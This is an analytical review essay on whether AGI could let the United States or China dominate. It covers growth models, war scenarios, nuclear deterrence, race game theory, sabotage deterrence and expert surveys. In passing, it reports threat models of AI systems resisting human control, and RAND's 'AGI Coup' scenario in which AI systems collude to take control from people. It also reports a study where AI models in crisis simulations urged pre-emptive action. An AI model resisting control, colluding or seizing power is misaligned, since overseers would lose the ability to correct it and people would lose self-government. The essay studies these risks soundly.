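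A lead can grow even while rivals are copying the technology. Sytsma describes a "flywheel" in which using AI widely generates experience that improves it, and better AI then spreads more widely. If hardware is plentiful, the leader pulls away when the product of these two effects' strengths exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. If both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, two effects with a strength of just over 0.2 each would be enough. Nobody has measured these strengths, so Sytsma tried values from 0 to 1. If hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over, in which the leader spends its extra income on data centres that its rival cannot afford.

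Sytsma then ran the model thousands of times with randomly chosen values. The two economies returned to balance in only about 20 percent of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment.

These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for λ. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs had a positive value, which is enough in this model to make the gap grow. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The upper limit of +0.50 depends on two guesses, that half of all software progress matters for the overall quality of AI and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up from its rival. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader ended up only about 30 percent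 richer on average.

The exercise is more useful for working out what a lasting lead would require. A country would almost certainly need AI that speeds up AI research mainly for the country that already has it. AI progress since 2024 has been very fast, and systems that write software and do research mathematics make it plausible that AI could speed up AI research. But rivals could still follow close behind, so fast progress at the frontier doesn't settle whether the speedup would mainly benefit the leading country.

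Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent the hundredfold gap by restricting the leader's hardware and slowing its research once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength effort succeeded in 68 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 percent with it. The real situation is less favourable to the follower than these results suggest, because the United States controls the best chips and China lacks them. Sytsma leaves out alliances and AI accidents, and assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly. He also distinguishes economic dominance from the ability to coerce others.

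### Inventing AI or using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have become great powers more by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies than by dominating the newest industry. Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view supports a similar conclusion about AI, because firms and government offices are slow to reorganise their work around a better model. If so, rivals have time to copy the model, and the country with the best engineers, managers and training gains the most.

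Armies face the same difficulty. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University, in *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* (Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek, 2026), stresses that AI is not itself a weapon. She cites Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military innovation, who compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. An army's gains from AI depend on its organisation and culture, and on skilled people who keep adjusting the systems as the fighting changes.

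Early evidence from civilian work fits this view. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI tools raised productivity by 14 percent, and an estimate that AI assisted with half an hour to three hours of work a week in many American jobs. Those gains are useful but would hardly change the world order, though they come from systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

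Military bureaucracies have adopted AI faster under the pressure of war. Lonergan describes how Ukraine uses AI in drones to recognise targets and manoeuvre, and reports that American forces used Claude to help generate thousands of targeting recommendations in Iran. But Ukraine's four years of experience with these tools suggests that an army can adopt AI enthusiastically and still not win quickly.

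Probably the best reason to doubt that AGI would spread as slowly as electricity and other earlier technologies is that it could help companies adopt it. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself or train the staff, but a system that can do nearly any cognitive job might do both. A company could also add AI workers without teaching its existing employees anything. But every AI worker would still need computing power, so a country with few chips would struggle to use AGI widely even if it had a copy of the best model.

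Jim Mitre of RAND made room for both arguments when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. He asked what the government would do if a lab announced a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers. Mitre and Predd divide the dangers into five problems:

1. AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind.
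2. It might gradually shift national power as armies adopt it, for instance by helping those who search for hidden forces more than those who hide them.
3. It might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, although knowing how to build a weapon is easier than building one.
4. It might become an independent actor that resists human control.
5. The race to build it might cause instability, even if the expected advantages never appear.

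Only a wonder weapon would give a clear advantage to the country that gets there first. If the change is gradual, Mitre says, countries that adopt a technology well have historically done better than those that invent it. Preparing for a wonder weapon would mean spending heavily on a few labs, while preparing for gradual change would mean training officers and reforming procurement. Mitre and Predd think Washington has to plan for both.

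### What could AGI do in a war?

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, supposes that one country has built AGI and asks what its army could do with it. He concludes that AGI would bring real advantages, because it could make better and faster decisions than human commanders, but that these advantages have limits and are easy to exaggerate.

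Better decisions give only a limited advantage because enemies avoid being predictable. Even a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors loses a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Weisiger's own example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which relied on a brilliant plan that would have failed if French and British generals had understood it sooner and cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble. He considers cyberwar the most promising area for AGI, but even there it would have no reliable way into critical systems kept disconnected from outside networks.

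Speed could matter more, since fast-moving swarms of drones might overwhelm local defences. But Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that works well becomes an obvious target, so an army with AGI would constantly lose equipment. Its success would depend on how fast factories could replace what it lost. That might favour China, which Aschenbrenner himself describes as better at building things.

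Both writers draw on American wars in Iraq but take different lessons from them. Weisiger agrees that an army unprepared for modern war should not fight a first-rate one, but he expects a smaller gap between two advanced armies when only one has AGI. He also notes that after its battlefield victories, the United States couldn't impose its preferred form of government on Iraq or Afghanistan, for reasons other than a lack of military power. He doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, because people may resist more fiercely if they suspect that a message comes from an enemy's machine.

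The biggest disagreement is about nuclear weapons. Weisiger assumes they are easier to hide than to find, while Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will change that. Weisiger doesn't disprove this prediction. But an attacker would need to find nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city, and it would have to trust a system that nobody had tested in a nuclear war. Most leaders would probably refuse to take that risk, though one who already expected to be attacked might accept it.

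Weisiger and Aschenbrenner disagree partly because they imagine different machines. Weisiger describes an AGI that is better than people on average but has blind spots an enemy could exploit, especially when it is first deployed. Aschenbrenner describes a superintelligence that invents new kinds of weapons. One could accept nearly everything Weisiger says about early AGI and still worry about what comes five years later.

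CNAS takes a similar view to Weisiger. Its report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and argues that building it would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The system would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and the political effects of the other four. Several of these can hurt the country that is ahead. The first government to deploy AGI might also be the first to face mass unemployment or lose control of its own systems.

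CNAS also doubts that the United States and China are racing toward the same goal. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps it never will. China may therefore be putting more of its effort into ordinary uses of AI, which would look like a mistake if Aschenbrenner is right but a good choice if Ding is. The report divides the future into periods when both countries are pursuing AGI, when one is close to it, when one has it, and when both have it. It concedes that these periods may blur together, because there might be no moment when an outsider could tell that AGI had arrived.

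Which of these views officials hold would affect what they do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

### RAND's eight futures

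In July 2025, Pavel and colleagues described eight possible worlds. They drafted scenarios from the existing literature, then revised and expanded them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They looked for the outcomes with the largest consequences, including improbable ones, so the scenarios are not forecasts. The scenarios differ in who benefits and in whether several actors are racing closely or one is clearly ahead.

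| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies adopt AGI quickly and deny chips to rivals | *The New '90s*: Washington controls AGI, and rivals trail by more than a year |
| Its adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: China and the United States reach rough parity | *Authoritarian Advantage*: China copes better with AGI's disruptions and exports the technology |
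| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems work together and take control from people |
| Development halts | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, and both powers cheat on it | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears permanent inferiority and threatens force |

The most important factor, according to Pavel and colleagues, is how centralised AGI development is, which depends largely on cost. If AGI needs enormous data centres, only a few companies and governments can build it. If somebody finds a cheaper method, or thieves publish a finished model, the world moves towards *The Wild Frontier*. Governments have some influence over centralisation because they can restrict chip exports, regulate who may do the research, and choose whether to fund a few developers or many.

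Scenarios that start out alike then diverge because of other factors. *The New '90s* assumes that AI is much better at finding weaknesses in computer systems than at repairing them, so Washington takes direct control. In the coalition scenario, attack and defence keep pace with each other, so governments can let the technology spread among friendly countries. *The AGI Coup* happens when companies rush and fail to make their systems do what they intended. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, the outcome depends on how well each society copes with unemployment and disinformation.

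In *Authoritarian Advantage*, China wins by using AI more widely. A country could be much better than its rivals at adopting AI, and that advantage might last longer than a technical secret. Diffusion, the theory that technology spreads and no country dominates for long, may therefore be less reassuring than people often think.

The table simplifies the possibilities. It counts *Cold War 2* as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its edge, even though neither side dominates the other. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two dimensions also influence each other, since rivalry between governments affects how centralised the research becomes. They assume from the start that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so they include no scenario in which it changes little, and none that matches the "normal technology" view.

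### The narrowing gap and the chip shortage

Segal doesn't assume that models will keep improving predictably or learn to improve themselves, so he wants American strategy to prepare for an uncertain distribution of power. He describes the AI world as bipolar for now. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three, and China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers.

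The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed since Aschenbrenner wrote. In 2024 he judged the best Chinese language models to be, at most, as good as those from second-tier American labs. In early 2026 Sarah Godek of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote in her contribution to Lonergan and colleagues that the two countries' models scored comparably on engineering tasks. This suggests that an American lead is hard to keep, as the diffusion argument predicts, though similar scores on one kind of task don't prove that the models are equally good overall.

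Some of the progress comes from copying. American companies have accused Chinese labs of "distillation", which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. This is cheaper than repeating the original research, but it may be less useful for overtaking the leader, because a lab that learns from a rival's model needs the rival to build it first. The leader could also keep its best system private, which would make catching up this way considerably slower.

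The main evidence on the other side is computing power. Aschenbrenner thought China could manage with older chipmaking methods, because the Huawei chips of the time performed only two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit on the largest data centres, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Godek reports that American export bans have nevertheless caused bottlenecks for Chinese models. China's own chips are improving, but smugglers still bring in American ones, which some leading Chinese models reportedly depended on.

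China has come close to the United States in some AI abilities with a much smaller share of the world's computing power, which counts against the idea that more chips bring a proportionate lead in model quality. China's shortage of chips could still hurt it later, when it wants to run millions of AI workers or if it needs AI to do AI research. Export controls may therefore do more to limit China's use of AGI than to stop China from building it.

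The case for domination looks much stronger if the question is whether the United States and China together would dominate everyone else. Godek points out that China releases many models openly, so other countries can get good algorithms free, but they still need computers to run them. They can rent computing power from American or Chinese companies, but then they must put military secrets on foreign machines. Or they can build their own data centres, which takes money, electricity, water and scarce chips. France may manage this, but most countries can't. American satellites also supply much of the intelligence that allied armies would feed into their AI systems, and the United States has been prioritising its own needs.

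AI can give one country power over another without AGI or a sudden leap in capability. A small country that depends on a foreign supplier for its army's AI has already lost some of its independence, even if the supplier never threatens to cut it off.

### Would companies gain the most?

Segal thinks AI companies are becoming geopolitical powers. They understand their systems better than regulators do, and they could set technical and safety standards before governments do. They could also cut off a weak state's access to models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. He quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. Segal believes a company that built superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

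Stephen Weymouth of Georgetown University makes a similar argument about supply in his discussion with Lonergan and Godek. A few private firms control advanced chips, large data centres and the best models, he says, so governments rely on tools they don't own. He expects governments to respond by stretching their coercive powers. His example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which escalated after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in January 2026 that military contracts allow any lawful use of AI. The dispute involved the "supply chain risk" label, which normally applies to firms with links to foreign adversaries. The administration also raised the possibility of using a law meant for wartime production, and Anthropic sued.

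The episode is better evidence that companies can bargain with a superpower than that they can overrule one, because the government had emergency powers and an army to set against Anthropic's contract and lawyer. Smaller countries have much less leverage because they can't easily punish an American company that refuses to serve them.

If competitors can match a company's model within months, customers can switch, prices fall, and much of the benefit goes to the people who use AI. A company could become more powerful than governments only if it kept its lead and its own government chose not to take control. The more valuable the lead became, the harder it would be for the government to hold back.

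## Would a race to build AGI make war more likely?

Even a mistaken fear of a rival's AGI could lead to war, but fear alone wouldn't be enough. In the collection of papers that Perry World House and RAND published in September 2025, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out that a race leads to war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and they decide that an attack is worth the likely consequences. Countries have often had a motive to attack, but wars between states are rare because deterrence usually works.

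### Four paths to war

In a preventive war, a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Mueller considers this the path to war most closely tied to the AGI race. The attack could range from missile strikes on data centres to hacking, sabotage or the assassination of researchers. It seems most likely before AGI exists, when one side appears about to win, though a country that already has AGI might also attack to keep others from getting it. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss might feel as desperate as Japan's did in 1941. But he also thinks China might choose to let the Americans build AGI, then steal the results and try to make better use of them.

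Governments could also go to war because they misjudge each other's strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore both expect to win. One may also enter a crisis without knowing that the other has hacked its systems. This danger exists before AGI and could continue after it. James Fearon of Stanford University, another contributor to the collection, sees a possible benefit, because generals who can't be sure their own systems will work have a reason not to start a war.

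Faster decisions are dangerous even without AGI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do great damage before anyone can intervene. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker nuclear powers might automate their launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Mueller doubts that wars start by accident and thinks strong historical evidence supports his view. But that evidence comes from wars in which people had time to think, so it may not apply to automated forces.

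The last path to war is weaker nuclear deterrence, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of AI that can track missiles. Making a first strike safe for the attacker would probably take AGI or superintelligence, but leaders might fear such a strike years before then. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified worries could make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

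Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to undo what scholars call the nuclear revolution. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak state can deter a much stronger one. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue may win.

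AGI would end this situation only if it made possible a successful first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers several ways it might do so and argues that states could counter most of them. If AGI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If it could stop every missile, an enemy could smuggle small bombs into the country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the biggest worry in that case.

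These answers support Fearon's conclusion that invading a nuclear power would remain extremely dangerous. But if rivals hide bombs in each other's cities, or launch missiles that nobody can redirect, deterrence may survive with a greater risk of accidents than today. Fearon accepts that such countermeasures are risky, but he is more afraid that AGI would help terrorists and other small groups make biological weapons. He thinks the United States and China might work together to prevent that.

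Mueller's worry applies even if Fearon is right, since mistaken fears could also lead to an attack. Mueller writes that the United States could dissuade China from attacking by protecting its own AI industry so that an attack would probably fail, by threatening to retaliate, or by giving China reasons to prefer peace, such as shared technology.

Leaving data centres exposed might reassure China that it could stop an American bid for domination, so protecting them could undermine that reassurance. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert attacks, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller therefore expects large wars to remain easier to deter than small acts of sabotage, which could still escalate.

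### Speed, secrecy and inspections

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues that a fast race could make war less likely. In her view, the most dangerous period is before AGI, when nobody knows how far a rival has come. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten that period, and AGI could then help leaders foresee how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions.

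Kreps assumes that rivals can see roughly how capable each other's systems are. But a race gives them reasons to hide their capabilities, and she accepts that a country that is open about its systems when others are not could lose out. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides some early evidence of how AI reasons in a crisis, using simulated nuclear crises in which AI models played the rival powers. In every game about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. The scenario given to at least one model included a warning that its opportunity might not return, which makes the finding less alarming. But the result does suggest that an AI adviser may repeat the assumptions in its instructions when it ought to question them.

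Brundage thinks the danger comes from speed. He reports that AI companies used to hold back some new models for many months, but that by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had adopted safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects similar pressure on governments as AI spreads through their armed forces, and he thinks some might feel they have to strike first.

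Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast, so the ambiguous period that Kreps fears may be short, which would leave governments less time to negotiate.

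Brundage wants countries to agree on basic safety and security standards and to check compliance partly by tracking advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, doubt that inspections would work because they could expose secrets, which Dafoe also feared. A nuclear inspector who visits a power plant learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft, but an AI inspector might need to see algorithms and data that matter to both the army and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

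One proposal is for a cartel of leading countries and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise, for instance by giving it digital watermarks or separate hardware. The proposal takes rockets as its precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s they kept the missiles in remote underground silos and the launchers above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

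A cartel might calm fears about AI weapons, but it would do less to calm fears about AGI itself, because Beijing couldn't tell from a watermark on a drone how close an American lab was to a breakthrough. Vaynman and Volpe are less concerned about this because they expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. If they are right, the main motive for preventive war largely disappears.

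### A model of cutting corners

Game theorists have tried to work out how much danger competitors would accept to win. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its main assumptions. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

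The original model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing another team win safely is worth 1 minus the enmity. Suppose Country A has a capability of 0.8, Country B has 0.6, both know these numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If both chose perfect safety, A would win and B's payoff would be 0.5. But if B cut its safety to 0.7, it would win with a score of −0.1 against A's −0.2, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.7.

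A can foresee this, so it cuts its own safety until B no longer gains by undercutting it. That happens at 0.4, which is A's lead of 0.2 divided by the enmity of 0.5. To beat A, B would now need a safety level below 0.2, so its expected payoff would also be below 0.2. Letting A win gives B 0.4 × 0.5, or exactly 0.2. A wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster, and both countries expect less than they would have got from perfect safety. Other leads and levels of enmity give different results:

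| A's lead | Enmity | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the risk of an AI accident is greatest when the race is close and the rivals are hostile. To their surprise, the risk also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This seems to conflict with Kreps's confidence in transparency, although she is concerned with war rather than accidents.

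Neither country can attack the other in this model, which is a serious omission. A large lead makes A more careful, but in the real world it might also tempt B to strike before it falls further behind. A government that widens its lead to gain time for safety work could therefore increase the risk of war while reducing the risk of an accident.

Later models differ on whether the fear of a shared disaster would slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 1 and π is 0.5, the prize must exceed 22 when D is 20, and 202 when D is 200. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike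 less attractive. In the AGI race, D doesn't affect the decision, because a country that expects its rival to build a dangerous AGI anyway gains no safety by waiting.

This result depends on the assumption that the rival won't stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose whether to race or pause. If the downsides of racing outweigh the benefits of winning, pausing can be in a state's own interest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Much depends on how large leaders think the risk is, which no model can determine.

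### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could restrain the race. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a country doesn't launch a nuclear attack because the victim would strike back. Under MAIM, a country disables a rival's project before it can produce superintelligence. If each side expects this, neither should try to dominate.

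Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals couldn't trust the promises of a country that alone had superintelligence. Rivals could use sabotage to stop it from getting that far, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and most labs have poor security. They would start with modest measures and escalate if these failed. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be a large number of AI systems designing their own successors without human help.

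*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Neither Iran nor wartime Germany had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are weak guides to what would happen between the United States and China.

One objection to MAIM is that governments can't observe each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips and sabotages what turns out to be an ordinary cloud-computing project. The United States could also miss a better algorithm, which wouldn't show up in satellite pictures. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility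 is a problem in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would at least encourage talks and inspections. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but inspections would still face the difficulties that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

A threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, including Mueller, argued that a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful because the country would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky research methods to avoid provoking an attack. That is a more modest benefit than preventing superintelligence.

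In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out sabotage that delays American development by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that events would unfold as MAIM describes. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China carries out this sabotage and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how someone can find each step of the argument plausible and still expect the whole to fail.

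Sabotage might also escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence but warns that better security could make hacking and covert sabotage impossible. Missiles might then be the only threat left, which would be much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against some kinds of protection that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. This is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the labs. A lab that a foreign government can sabotage is probably also easier for thieves to enter.

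The leading country could instead try to convince its rival not to fear it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses game theory to study how a country might do this, for example by limiting its own future options. Delaney doubts that anything could reliably bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage, although training AI systems to refuse to overthrow foreign governments might help. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for new military threats, without trying to win the race or slow it.

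### Is there really an AGI race?

At a Perry World House conference in October 2025, participants criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, because its timelines and measures keep shifting and nobody has defined victory. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck, 2025) reports that participants generally thought pre-emptive strikes on data centres were unlikely and expected nuclear deterrence to hold. They were more worried about the speed and opacity of military AI in the near term. Several speakers said that companies and investors had a financial interest in talking up the race.

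CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) makes a related objection to comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing. Those projects had a clear end, whereas developing AI and spreading its benefits is a long effort by a whole society. This is a good reason to doubt that one country will suddenly win. But a war is still possible, because without a clear end to the race, a nervous government might conclude at any time that its rival is about to win.

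The label may also help create the race it describes, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018. Rendall and colleagues give two recent American examples: a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024, and President Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI wins. They see less evidence that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they fear the United States could provoke it into doing so. Mueller similarly advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

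Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and they hope governments will become more willing to disrupt such projects. A government that accepted this view might hold back from building superintelligence, but it might also decide that a rival's ambitious research programme already justified an attack.

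## What do foreign-policy and national-security specialists expect?

Between November 2025 and July 2026, three American think tanks surveyed people who work on foreign policy and security. Most of those who gave a forecast for AGI expected it within about ten years. Respondents also tended to expect weak international rules and more dangerous relations between the great powers, but very few expected a single country to dominate the world.

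### Who took part

| | CFR | Atlantic Council | IST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 30 to June 16, 2026 | November and December 2025 | April 30 to July 15, 2026 |
| Responses | 362, of which 237 were complete | 447 | 111 |
| Recruitment | Emails to members and partner institutes | The council's own network | Professional networks and referrals |
| Location | 84% based in North America | 52% US citizens | All based in the United States |
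| Subject | Frontier AI and world order in 2035 | The world in 2036 | AI and US national security |

Few of the answers came from abroad, although CFR's partner institutes are spread around the world. Brandt and Segal report that 119 people answered only the first two of the four sections. The results on war, companies and the economy therefore come from roughly 240 people, a third fewer than those on who will build frontier AI. Of those who described their work, 43 percent were in the private sector, including 10 percent in AI labs or infrastructure. Nearly three-quarters rated their knowledge of international relations highly, but only 39 percent did so for the technical side of AI.

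Respondents to the survey in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* came from 72 countries, but 231 were American, four were Indian and one was a citizen of China. About three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. Only a few of the questions concerned AI, and the rest covered topics ranging from NATO to wars over fresh water.

IST's group was the smallest and the closest to government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing a survey of more than 70 questions. About 87 percent of those who completed it had worked for the U.S. government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Nearly all had also worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they don't represent typical military officers or diplomats. The Future of Life Institute, which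 funded the survey, organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its funders do not determine its conclusions.

### When would AGI arrive?

The Atlantic Council found that 58 percent of its respondents expected AGI by 2036. IST's respondents expected it sooner. When asked for the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of "AGI-like" systems, they gave a median answer of 2032. Sixty-three percent of them answered 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent answered 2035 or earlier.

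IST also asked when superintelligence would follow AGI. The median answer was 2038, and the typical respondent expected it about five years after AGI. Twenty people said it would never happen. Seventeen respondents gave years that were out of order, such as a 90 percent year earlier than their 50 percent year, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept only those respondents' best guesses.

Both think tanks define AGI demandingly, so their definitions probably don't explain much of the gap between 58 and 80 percent. Timing may explain more. IST began its survey about five months after the Atlantic Council did, in a year of rapid progress. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that IST's survey opened right after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, appeared. IST's respondents also knew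 more about AI policy than most strategists do, and people who choose to work on AI may be more inclined to expect rapid advances.

In interviews for the same report, the Atlantic Council's own technology staff disagreed about AGI. Graham Brookie, who runs the technology programmes, called it highly likely. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former government adviser on AI, doubted that more data and computing power would necessarily produce it. Emerson Brooking, who works on disinformation, thought progress would soon hit something like a ceiling, though the systems released since then don't suggest that it has.

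### Who would control frontier AI?

CFR asked respondents to place the world of 2035 on a hundred-point slider, from one where two or three actors could build frontier AI to one where dozens could. Forty-six percent chose the concentrated half and 54 percent the diffused half. Only 10 percent chose a position between 40 and 60, so the nearly even split reflects two camps. Older respondents tended to expect diffusion.

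Brandt and Segal offer two possible explanations. Respondents might disagree about scaling laws, the observed pattern in which AI improves predictably with more data, more computing power and larger models. If the pattern holds, frontier AI should stay expensive, so few will be able to afford it. Or respondents might have understood "diffusion" differently. Their shorter article about the same survey, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, mentions only the first explanation.

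The second explanation deserves more attention, because CFR didn't specify whether an "actor" meant a company or a country. If companies count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already make three, before including any in China. Someone who expected the present situation to last could reasonably have chosen the concentrated end of the scale while thinking of two countries, or a point further along while thinking of half a dozen companies. The 46 percent also includes everyone on that side of the midpoint, not only those who expected two or three actors.

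CFR then asked how various events would change these estimates. More than 60 percent thought nationalising a leading lab, or a serious AI accident, would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. More than 65 percent thought a powerful open-source model would spread it more widely, and as many expected that effect if a group of poorer countries built shared computing power. Fifty-three percent thought a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China would concentrate frontier AI. More surprisingly, 43 percent thought a binding treaty would too. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, which limited how many countries could have the technology.

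Power can be concentrated without one actor dominating, since two or three actors can hold each other in check. When the Atlantic Council asked more directly about domination, only 7 percent of respondents expected the United States to be the world's dominant power in 2036, and 4 percent expected China to be. About nine in ten expected either two rival blocs or several centres of power.

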